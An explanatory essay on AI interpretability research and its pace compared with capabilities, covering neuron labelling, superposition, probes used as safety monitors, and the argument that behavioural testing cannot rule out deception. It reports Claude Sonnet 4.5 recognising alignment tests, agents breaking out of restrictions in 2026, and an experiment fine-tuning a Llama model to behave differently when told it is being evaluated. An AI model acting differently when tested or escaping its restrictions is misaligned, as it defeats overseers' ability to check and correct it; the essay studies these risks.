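# Is slow progress in AI interpretability a reason for concern or for relief?

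## What interpretability is and what the disagreement is about

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. It studies neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other modern AI. The companies that make these programs cannot explain in any detail how they work. Researchers have been trying to change that since the mid-2010s, and few of them think a complete account is close. They disagree about how bad this is. Many are alarmed because powerful models are already in wide use and nobody can check them by examining their internal workings. Others reply that understanding a model could also help developers build a stronger one sooner, so slow progress has a benefit.

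### Why trained networks are opaque

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for that, and anyone who wonders why can read it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to show how different neural networks are from ordinary programs.

Developers create a network by choosing a general-purpose structure with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and then training it. They feed in an example, such as the opening of a sentence from the web, compare the network's output with the word that came next, and adjust the parameters to bring the output slightly closer to that word. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The resulting parameters produce good answers, but no human chose their values, and nothing labels what each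 one does. People in the field often compare the process to growing a plant.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that researchers can see every parameter and every activation in a network but don't know what the numbers mean. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it handles a particular input. The writer Dean Ball counts this access as a head start over most natural sciences, where getting the data is itself a major obstacle. He also points out, in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), that engineers ran steam engines for a long time before thermodynamics explained them.

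### Neurons, features, circuits and probes

A neural network might sort photographs by whether they show a car. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which outputs a number called its activation. In a simple design, the neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In the 2010s, researchers studying image models found some neurons with high activations for wheels and others with high activations for whole cars.

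"Wheel" is then a feature of this network, meaning a concept that the network represents in one neuron or across many. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define the term more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. They add that the notion is still hard to define and that some features may not match any human concept.

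A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. In the image models that Amodei describes, wheel detectors raise a car neuron's activation when wheels appear low in the picture, and other visual signals raise or lower it. Someone who knows this circuit can guess in advance that the model might well mistake a market stall on large wheels for a car. Language models have circuits too. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

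A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. To build one for wheels, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled photographs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple formula that predicts the label from those numbers. If the formula also works on new photographs, the layer contains information about wheels. The probe doesn't show how the network computed that information or whether the network uses it. The same procedure, with labels for "harmful request" or "deception" instead of "wheel", produces a safety monitor that needs little enough computation to run while people use the model.

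Probes and circuit analysis are white-box methods, because they use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, for example by showing it a hundred images of market stalls and counting how often it answers "car". Reading a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, is also a black-box method, because that text is an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the white-box branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts and tries to work out what they do, from work that starts with a concept and looks for it inside the network, as a probe does.

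Real networks are messier than this example. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A layer of *n* neurons produces *n* numbers, which mark a point in a space of *n* dimensions. With one neuron per feature, the layer has room for *n* features. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can fit more features by giving each its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference between them.

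Bereska and Gavves reproduce a toy model that shows when this is useful. The model compresses a list of five features, *x*, into two numbers, *h* = *Wx*, then tries to recover the list as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). *W* is a table of parameters, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, giving more weight to important features. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them the model can store in two numbers, because two overlapping features rarely appear together.

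If a network's features do overlap, researchers have to separate them before studying them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in one of its mid-sized commercial models.

Superposition is still a contested hypothesis. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who helped propose it, argued in October 2026 that the cat-and-car neuron simply responds to a V shape that both images share, and that researchers can often read neurons directly. He calls this a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Nanda doubts that reading neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which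 might play a quite different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

### Four meanings of "lack of progress"

Some people who complain about lack of progress mean that the field is slow in absolute terms. Nanda entered it hoping that researchers might come to understand everything important in a model, but he now says this has not worked out. His team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was disappointed by ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). But slow progress alone is little evidence of danger, because it would not be a concern if the thing being studied were harmless.

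Interpretability can progress quickly and still fall behind capabilities, meaning what models can do, whether or not they are safe. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet on a reliable way to diagnose problems inside advanced models within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, even with rapid progress, the diagnostic method would arrive after the AI it was needed for.

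Progress may instead be too slow for what safety needs, though that depends on how much one expects of interpretability. Nanda no longer expects it, or any other method, to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. More modest goals are achievable. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda's team cites the episode because the researchers repaired a flawed test with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

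That case also fits a fourth reading, on which progress is uneven because useful tools improve while full understanding does not. Nanda's team at DeepMind has given SAEs a lower priority and recommends trying the simplest method first and judging methods by their results on concrete tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this policy makes the unevenness worse. White-box work takes more resources than black-box work, so if usefulness is the only test, white-box projects survive only if they outperform black-box methods, regardless of how much they add to understanding. The objection has some force, although the team still pursues ambitious reverse engineering as one of several approaches. Unevenness matters for the wider dispute because a narrow tool and a general theory may have different side effects. A good account of how networks reason might give a developer many hints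 about how to train a stronger model, while a probe for harmful requests gives few.

### The two positions

Those who see slow progress as simply a loss begin with the models already in use. A developer who cannot see inside a model has to judge it by its behaviour, and a model that behaves well only when tested will pass. The Sonnet 4.5 episode was a mild instance of this, caught in time. As models take on more work with less supervision, missing such a problem does more harm, and people rely more on systems that nobody can inspect. Amodei describes the situation as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he wants interpretability to have more researchers, more money and, if possible, more time.

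The argument for relief also starts from how poorly people understand AI models. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) says this makes models harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. Successful research would ease all three problems, so it would also help people build more capable models. An unintended gain in capabilities from safety work is called a capability externality. In interpretability the gain is sometimes intended, since Sharkey and colleagues count better training and design among the field's goals. People who worry about the externality usually want differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge faster than the knowledge that creates the danger. If interpretability helped the builders of stronger models more than the people trying to make them safe, slow progress would leave more time for safety work.

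Hardly anyone wants interpretability research to fail. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote one of the best-known warnings, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), but he says near the start that he still supports the research. He ranks it among the best incremental work that many people can do, and he wanted the field to grow. At the time, he guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought researchers who reach such insights should share them only with colleagues committed to not using them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to stop publishing capabilities research openly. Slow progress is therefore only a partial and conditional relief on this view, which holds that success would have a downside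 and that the downside might come early.

### What the answer turns on

The gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain is hard to measure because the two have no common unit. Capability can be measured by how long a task a model can finish, and explanation by how many neurons somebody has explained, though the second figure depends on what "explained" means. Cammarata's essay compares 1.7% of neurons explained in a 2023 study with roughly 90% in a newer model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that this is not a like-for-like comparison. According to an old argument, the gap can only widen, because faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain until they are useless to humans. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford sets out this argument in order to answer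 it.

Experiments can directly test how much understanding adds to safety. In one design, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask several teams to find it, giving only some of them access to an SAE. The records of monitors in real products are a harder test, because users try to evade the monitors. In both settings, the important measure is how much white-box methods improve on black-box ones. If a team could have found the hidden goal just as quickly by questioning the model, the white-box work added nothing.

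The main evidence about interpretability's effect on capabilities comes from past cases in which an interpretability finding led someone to build a better model. These cases are hard to interpret. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about one such claim, knew of several papers that credit earlier interpretability work but of no resulting advance that had lasted as models grew. The commenter cautioned that few advances of any kind last, so each case is weak evidence, and that a single success could matter a great deal. How many cases there are also depends on what counts as a capability. A reply to Soares holds that any method that can steer a powerful system is a capability almost by definition, and anyone who uses that definition will find externalities everywhere.

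The order in which the safety and capability effects arrive matters as well as their size, because a safety gain is worth more before dangerous models exist than afterwards. Soares expects that an interpretability field successful enough to change the outcome will produce serious capability improvements before it saves anyone. Nobody can observe the order in advance, so the evidence consists of forecasts and inferences from partial successes. The repaired test of Sonnet 4.5 shows that some safety benefit can arrive long before full understanding, but one corrected test is far smaller than the benefits Soares was talking about, which would be large enough to decide how the arrival of powerful AI turns out.

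## How far interpretability has come compared with capabilities

In 2023 OpenAI tried to find out how many neurons in a language model had a function that a person could describe. It chose its 2019 model GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. That was too many to study by hand, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to do most of the work.

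GPT-4 read passages marked with one neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A separate run of GPT-4 then used only that description to estimate how active the neuron would be at each word of new passages. The neuron's score was, in effect, the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. It was 1 if the two rose and fell in perfect step and about 0 if the description was useless. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the estimates account for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half (0.7² = 0.49).

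Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) scored above 0.7. This was the project's most generous measure, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The new passages included some on which the neuron was highly active, and a rough description does well on those. When the team scored neurons only on randomly chosen passages, 732 (0.2%) scored above 0.7, and only 86 met a threshold of 0.9. The count varied by a factor of 60 within a single project, depending on the test.

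A low score could mean that the neuron responded to unrelated things, that GPT-4 had missed a simple pattern, or that GPT-4 had described the pattern correctly but estimated the neuron's activity poorly from that description. Many researchers drew the first conclusion because the superposition hypothesis already predicted neurons that respond to unrelated things.

### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata was one of those researchers. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence.

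Cammarata starts from the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55 in Inception v1, which Google built in 2014. A 2020 paper he co-wrote under Chris Olah made it a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. He says that after thousands of hours of studying the model, it took him about five seconds to spot the V that a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes lower its activation. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V in common.

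It is fair to be suspicious of an explanation like this, because a clever person with enough time can find a link between almost any set of objects. *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which are linked because they all come from Italy. The V-shape explanation is better than a link found after the fact because it also predicts what the neuron will ignore. The Hindustan Times reports that a fox's face sets it off, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. Someone who thought of it as an "animals and vehicles" neuron would have wrongly expected it to respond to the dobermann. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in the same model that detect a pose or shape shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

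He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training would find it hard to connect the first and last of these.

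Under recursive generalization, things share a neuron because they are similar in some way that matters to the network's task, whereas under superposition they are unrelated and seldom occur together. If recursive generalization is the main reason neurons appear jumbled, researchers can read them directly and avoid any errors a sparse autoencoder would introduce.

Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things also turn out to follow a pattern. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata describing a neuron in a recent language model that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, and a translation of the Bengali also suggested a connection to "pr".

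### What 70% and 90% mean

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and examined a random sample of 500 neurons. He estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning.

For a share *p* in a random sample of *n*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% range extends roughly twice that on either side, so the share in the whole model is probably between 66% and 74%, or about 203,000 to 227,000 neurons. Sampling error is therefore not a serious worry, but the calculation assumes that Cammarata judged each of the 500 neurons correctly. If another researcher had used a stricter idea of "one main meaning" and accepted only half of them, the figure would drop by far more than 4 points.

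The figure for newer models is higher. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Activations in this model can be positive or negative, and each direction can have its own job. Counting poles can give a higher percentage than counting neurons. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then 80% to 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often two failing poles belong to the same neuron.

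The 1.7% and 70% figures both describe GPT-2 XL, but they rest on different standards, so they don't show that understanding has grown fortyfold in three years. In 2023 a description had to predict the neuron's activations well enough to meet a numerical threshold, whereas in 2026 a neuron had to have one main meaning. A neuron can easily meet the newer standard and fail the older one. For example, "responds to V shapes" may be a good account of a neuron's main function and still predict badly how active it will be on a given photograph, because the strength of the response depends on angle, size, contrast and many smaller factors that the description leaves out.

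The tools changed as well. Part of the increase probably comes from using better AI models to look for patterns. That part is real progress, because the patterns GPT-4 missed were there all along. But nobody yet knows how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a more lenient standard. Researchers could largely separate the two by putting the new descriptions of the 500 neurons through the 2023 procedure and counting how many score above 0.7. If 60% did, the essay would be as important as its admirers think, but if only 5% did, most of the apparent gain would have come from the change of standard.

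### What other researchers made of it

The most enthusiastic praise came from people who don't work on interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, was nearly as enthusiastic on social media, but his longer piece warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. One observer joked that OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability were greeting the essay like the second coming, while researchers who do, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, called it fine.

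Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning. He has some grounds for this, because Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, arguing that the meanings are similar from the network's point of view. That may be the right way to think about networks, but it also makes it easier for a neuron to count as having a single meaning.

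Nanda's broader doubt about reading neurons one at a time would remain even if every label were correct, because neurons work in combination. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more. Most of these combinations surely don't matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones do, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is still an open question.

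Chris Potts of Stanford was harsher. He regards the essay as little more than a guess and thinks it leaves the hard problems as hard as they were, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, gave his estimate of less than 0.01% while complaining that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because researchers could name the main job of most neurons and still know very little about how those jobs combine to produce an answer. Cammarata is counting the neurons whose main job somebody can name, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's inner workings researchers understand, which would include how the neurons work together.

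Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. Roon had predicted that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky did lower it slightly.

Cammarata claims less than some of his admirers do. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) points out that his essay separates observations, proposed explanations and speculation, and the idea that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs falls under speculation. Four days after the essay appeared, he and his colleagues were still planning to publish the evidence on language models soon, in a technical companion paper. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on 6 November, three weeks after the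 essay, that South African experts considered the findings unverified. One of them, Steven Boykey Sidley of Rhodes University, noted that the work had not been peer reviewed. The 70% and 90% figures remain one team's estimates until other researchers can check the sample, the labels and the thresholds.

### Why DeepMind changed course, and an answer

Cammarata's optimism is striking partly because the field had been losing confidence for about two years. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* summarizes the history. In 2023 researchers split the activations of a small, 512-neuron network into features that people could understand, including one that seemed to represent God. Hopes rose, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, the same approach was running into trouble on real language models. Teams that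 mapped the features of the same model produced different maps. The God feature turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to God. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well as the maps.

Some of the early success may also have come from misleading measurements. Researchers commonly judge a sparse autoencoder by summary scores, such as how easily another AI model can describe its features. Those scores often fail to distinguish features that a network learned in training from patterns in a network with random parameters. A random network hasn't learned anything, so a high score for one at least partly reflects something other than learned features, perhaps structure already in the text.

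Against this background, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 why Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Besides being generally disappointed, the team had found in its own experiments that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at a practical safety task. It also worried that researchers working towards complete understanding had no good way to tell whether they were getting closer, since an elegant partial explanation feels like progress whether or not it leads anywhere. Meanwhile, as the Sonnet 4.5 episode illustrated, models had become capable enough to show the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. The team could now test whether a technique helped with a problem of that kind.

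Gao replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He had worked on the 2023 neuron project and knew how badly an attempt at large-scale explanation could go, but he thought reports of the ambitious programme's failure were exaggerated. He argued that two models may behave identically, one because it shares its developers' goals and the other because it is pretending to, and that understanding the mechanism could distinguish them when more testing could not. He also expected real understanding to carry over to future systems better than techniques tuned to current ones.

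His main evidence was a result from his own team at OpenAI, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao and colleagues trained small language models while forcing most of the parameters to be zero, whereas most interpretability research tries to make sense of networks that have already been trained. A zero parameter is effectively a missing connection, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, which left the circuit for that task.

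In one task, the model had to close a quotation in Python code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit was small enough for the researchers to follow from beginning to end. It detects the opening mark, identifies it as single or double, and copies that information to the place where the quotation closes. The researchers tested this explanation and found that the model could still do the task when they disabled everything except the circuit, but not when they disabled only the circuit. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary networks of similar ability.

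This is a much stricter kind of understanding than a label on a neuron, because it covers the connections and has withstood an attempt to disprove it. It is also much more limited in scope. Forcing more parameters to zero makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Making the model larger recovers some of the lost capability, but the researchers had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. The largest models Cammarata has looked at have trillions of parameters, at least ten thousand times as many. Companies don't sell models built this way, so the method would need either to become much more efficient or to explain ordinary networks after they are trained, for which the team had only preliminary results.

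Gao's results answer the DeepMind team's worry that nobody can tell whether ambitious work is advancing, because researchers can measure the size of the circuits and of the model they come from. The results don't show that the work will be ready in time, which was the team's other concern, and the speed of capability growth makes that concern harder to dismiss.

### The capability record

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of that speed. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not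 mean the model can work unsupervised for two hours, or that it is reliable on such tasks.

GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In March 2026, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon therefore grew more than 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated a faster rate of one doubling every 89 days since 2024.

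METR lowered some of its recent values by up to 20% in March 2026 after correcting its method. The correction hardly matters because the trend is so steep that losing 20% of its horizon sets a model back by only about a month. METR's shortage of long tasks is a more serious limit. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present set, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and nobody can be confident about the latest part of the trend. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that can be scored.

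The research group Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the models' scores. GPT-4 scores 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) about 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Epoch puts the recent pace at 14 or 15 points a year and finds that the best score has risen much faster since spring 2024 than before. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which measure performance on questions with checkable answers better than they measure judgement or reliability. Still, METR and Epoch both find rapid growth using quite different methods, and the index shows no sign that growth had slowed by September 2026.

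### Comparing records that share no unit

Explained neurons are measured as a percentage and time horizons in hours, so the gap between them can't be calculated by subtraction. Comparing growth ratios is also misleading. The share of GPT-2 XL neurons with an accepted explanation rose about 40-fold between the two studies, and time horizons rose more than 270-fold over roughly the same years. This doesn't mean that capabilities grew seven times as fast, because the share of neurons can never exceed 100%, while the time horizon has no upper limit. The neuron figures also come from two different tests, whereas METR has put successive models through broadly the same one.

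Interpretability has no equivalent of the time horizon, a single test that researchers repeat on each new generation of models. It has many separate results, each with its own standard of success. So anyone who claims that the gap between what models can do and what people can explain is widening or closing is relying on judgement for at least half of the comparison.

A model's age when researchers explain it to a given standard is a rough substitute for a shared unit. GPT-2 XL was about three and a half years old when OpenAI published its neuron labels. Qwen3-32B was about a year and a half old when Cammarata published his audit, and he reports similar results for Kimi K3, a newer and much larger model. If his findings hold up, the delay in labelling neurons has shrunk considerably, even though the models have grown enormously. The delay for complete, tested circuits can't be calculated,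 because nobody has explained any commercial language model to that standard, and GPT-2 XL, now seven years old, is still largely unexplained.

Growing capabilities may even help with the labels. Cammarata used AI tools for his second look at GPT-2 XL, and Ball expects AI agents to be able to do much of this work at large scale. Cammarata also thinks that larger models are easier to read, because they have enough neurons for each to have a narrower function, and that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, like words in a crossword. The higher figure for Qwen3-32B fits the idea that larger models are easier to read, but it is weak evidence because it is for poles rather than neurons. If Cammarata is right, the old argument that explanations must become less manageable as models grow is wrong, at least for single neurons. It could still be right for combinations of neurons,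 whose number rises much faster than the number of neurons.

By any reasonable measure, interpretability is far behind capabilities, though it is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Companies already sell models that can often complete tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Researchers' most complete explanations cover tasks such as closing a quotation mark, in small models built for the purpose. In the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents from leading companies broke out of their restrictions and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing. Better interpretability might not have prevented this, since closer reading of the agents' messages and logs could have exposed much of it. But the incidents show that some developers were not keeping track of what their systems did, let alone explaining why.

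## The argument that opaque systems cannot be trusted

Developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release mainly by testing it. Many people who find the slow pace of interpretability alarming think that tests cannot settle the matter. Their argument has four premises:

1. The same behaviour in tests can have different internal causes.
2. A capable model may act differently when it matters.
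3. Only evidence about a model's internals can separate the models that would do this from those that would not.
4. Without that evidence, people who trust the model trust it more than they have reason to.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a toy example in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Software agents have to cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava. Their developer tests them on 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around a bridge. A cautious agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. A shortcut-taking agent tries to use as few steps as possible, and takes the safe path only where guardrails are dense, as they are in the tests. Both agents cross safely in every test. In real use, the guardrails appear only half the time, and the shortcut-taking agent cuts across the lava where they are missing.

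Another million layouts with guardrails would not help the developer tell these agents apart, but reading their decision rules would. The example also includes a clumsy agent, which does not seek shortcuts but needs the guardrails to find its way. It too passes the tests and fails without guardrails. More varied training might fix the clumsy agent but might only teach the shortcut-taking agent to look for a subtler clue, so the developer needs to know which agent they have.

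### Amodei's case

Amodei makes the argument most fully in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He accepts that testers can learn something by talking to a model, but he compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. A deceitful model controls the answers that testers would use to detect its deceit.

In his view, many of the risks people associate with AI come from its opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour they never intended, so they struggle to rule it out. They can find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) only by trial and error. Companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. In mortgage assessment and some other fields, the law requires an explanation that an opaque model cannot give. And if a model could suffer, its own reports would be poor evidence, because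 training might accidentally have taught it to pretend to be fine.

The four premises fit some of these risks better than others. Jailbreaks are not concealed from testers, so more testing finds more of them, although opacity slows the search. Deception is harder to test for because it makes the test results themselves unreliable, and the same problem affects a model's reports about its own welfare.

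Amodei wants developers to examine AI models the way doctors use MRI scans, first to diagnose a disease and later to see whether a drug has worked. Developers would check a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, among other problems, then retrain it and examine it again. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. To allow time for this, Amodei suggests that democracies use export controls on chips to gain a lead of a year or two, and devote part of it to making interpretability work.

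Amodei thinks interpretability should play the role for alignment that a test set plays in machine learning, where researchers hold back some examples from training to check what a model has learned. If developers trained a model to produce clean scans, it might learn to produce them while keeping the problem, and the scan would become as unreliable as the behaviour it was supposed to check. He also advises against consulting the scan too often during one training run, because every correction based on it leaks a little information into training. Evidence from a model's internals therefore has an advantage over evidence from its behaviour only while developers keep the internal evidence out of training.

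### Would a model act differently when it matters?

In April 2025 Amodei conceded that experimenters had got models to lie only in somewhat artificial conditions, and that nobody had found a model with a general tendency to deceive people to gain power. He thinks the evidence is lacking partly because models are opaque, so researchers cannot observe deceitful thoughts as they occur. That may explain why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

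The premise looks more plausible now than it did then. Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean test results turned out to depend partly on its recognising the tests, though this falls well short of a plan to deceive anyone. The agents that broke out of their restrictions in the summer of 2026 did more harm, but their logs showed what they had done, so they are better evidence of poor supervision than of models hiding their aims from testers.

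Some people object that training favours simple solutions, and that "behave well" is a simpler rule than "behave well if this looks like a test". Santos-Grueiro tested how hard it is to create the more complicated rule. He used ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples, here about 1,500) to teach a small Llama model to give a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label otherwise. With the standard announcement, the model chose "refuse" almost every time.

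He then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. Over 2,880 cases, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither label. It had learned to recognise particular wording more than the situation.

The experiment weakens the objection from simplicity, because the switch was easy to install. But Santos-Grueiro installed it on purpose and presents it only as proof that such models can exist. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces them. To hide its behaviour from competent testers, a model would also need to recognise tests from much subtler clues than a fixed phrase, as Sonnet 4.5 apparently could.

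### Can testing establish reliability without an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on results, which in medicine have often been a better guide than explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate but opaque diagnostic system in favour of a simpler, less accurate one will harm patients by missing diseases that the opaque system would have caught.

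Testers can estimate how often a system fails without knowing how it works. Suppose a diagnostic system makes no serious error in *n* randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 3,000 cases without a serious error, it is reasonable to believe that the system makes one less than once in a thousand cases.

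Computational reliabilism is a general philosophical theory of when to believe an algorithm's output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines it as the view that people are justified in believing the output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. They can establish reliability from outside, through technical performance, sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny, much as they do with a microscope.

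Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough. He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It classified about 95% of their photographs correctly, and they checked for several ordinary sources of error. He still calls it unreliable, because nobody has good grounds for believing that faces reveal criminality. Describing how the network measured eyes and mouths would not have supplied those grounds. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that when a user disagrees with an opaque system, reliabilism settles whom to believe only if one of them is demonstrably more reliable, and such cases are rare and hard to establish.

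The medical argument may not extend to advanced AI systems that can detect when they are being tested. An aspirin tablet cannot respond to being in a trial, and presumably neither can a network that only classifies retinal scans. But some language models can recognise tests, and for them 3,000 clean results put an upper limit on the error rate only in situations that the model identifies as tests.

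Santos-Grueiro expresses this formally. Let θ and θ′ be two possible models, and let *D* be any set of results that a test could produce. If *P*θ(*D*) = *P*θ′(*D*) for every *D*, no method of reading the results can tell which model produced them, however different the two are elsewhere. The proof is short because it assumes that such a pair exists. His formula for how differently one model can behave in tests and in use is more informative:

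*V* ≤ √(2 · *I*(*Z*; *R*))

Here *V* is the largest possible difference between the probability of an action in tests and its probability in use. *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much the model's observations, *Z*, reveal about which setting it is in, *R*, in nats, a unit of information like the bit. If the observations reveal nothing, *V* is zero and the medical argument applies again.

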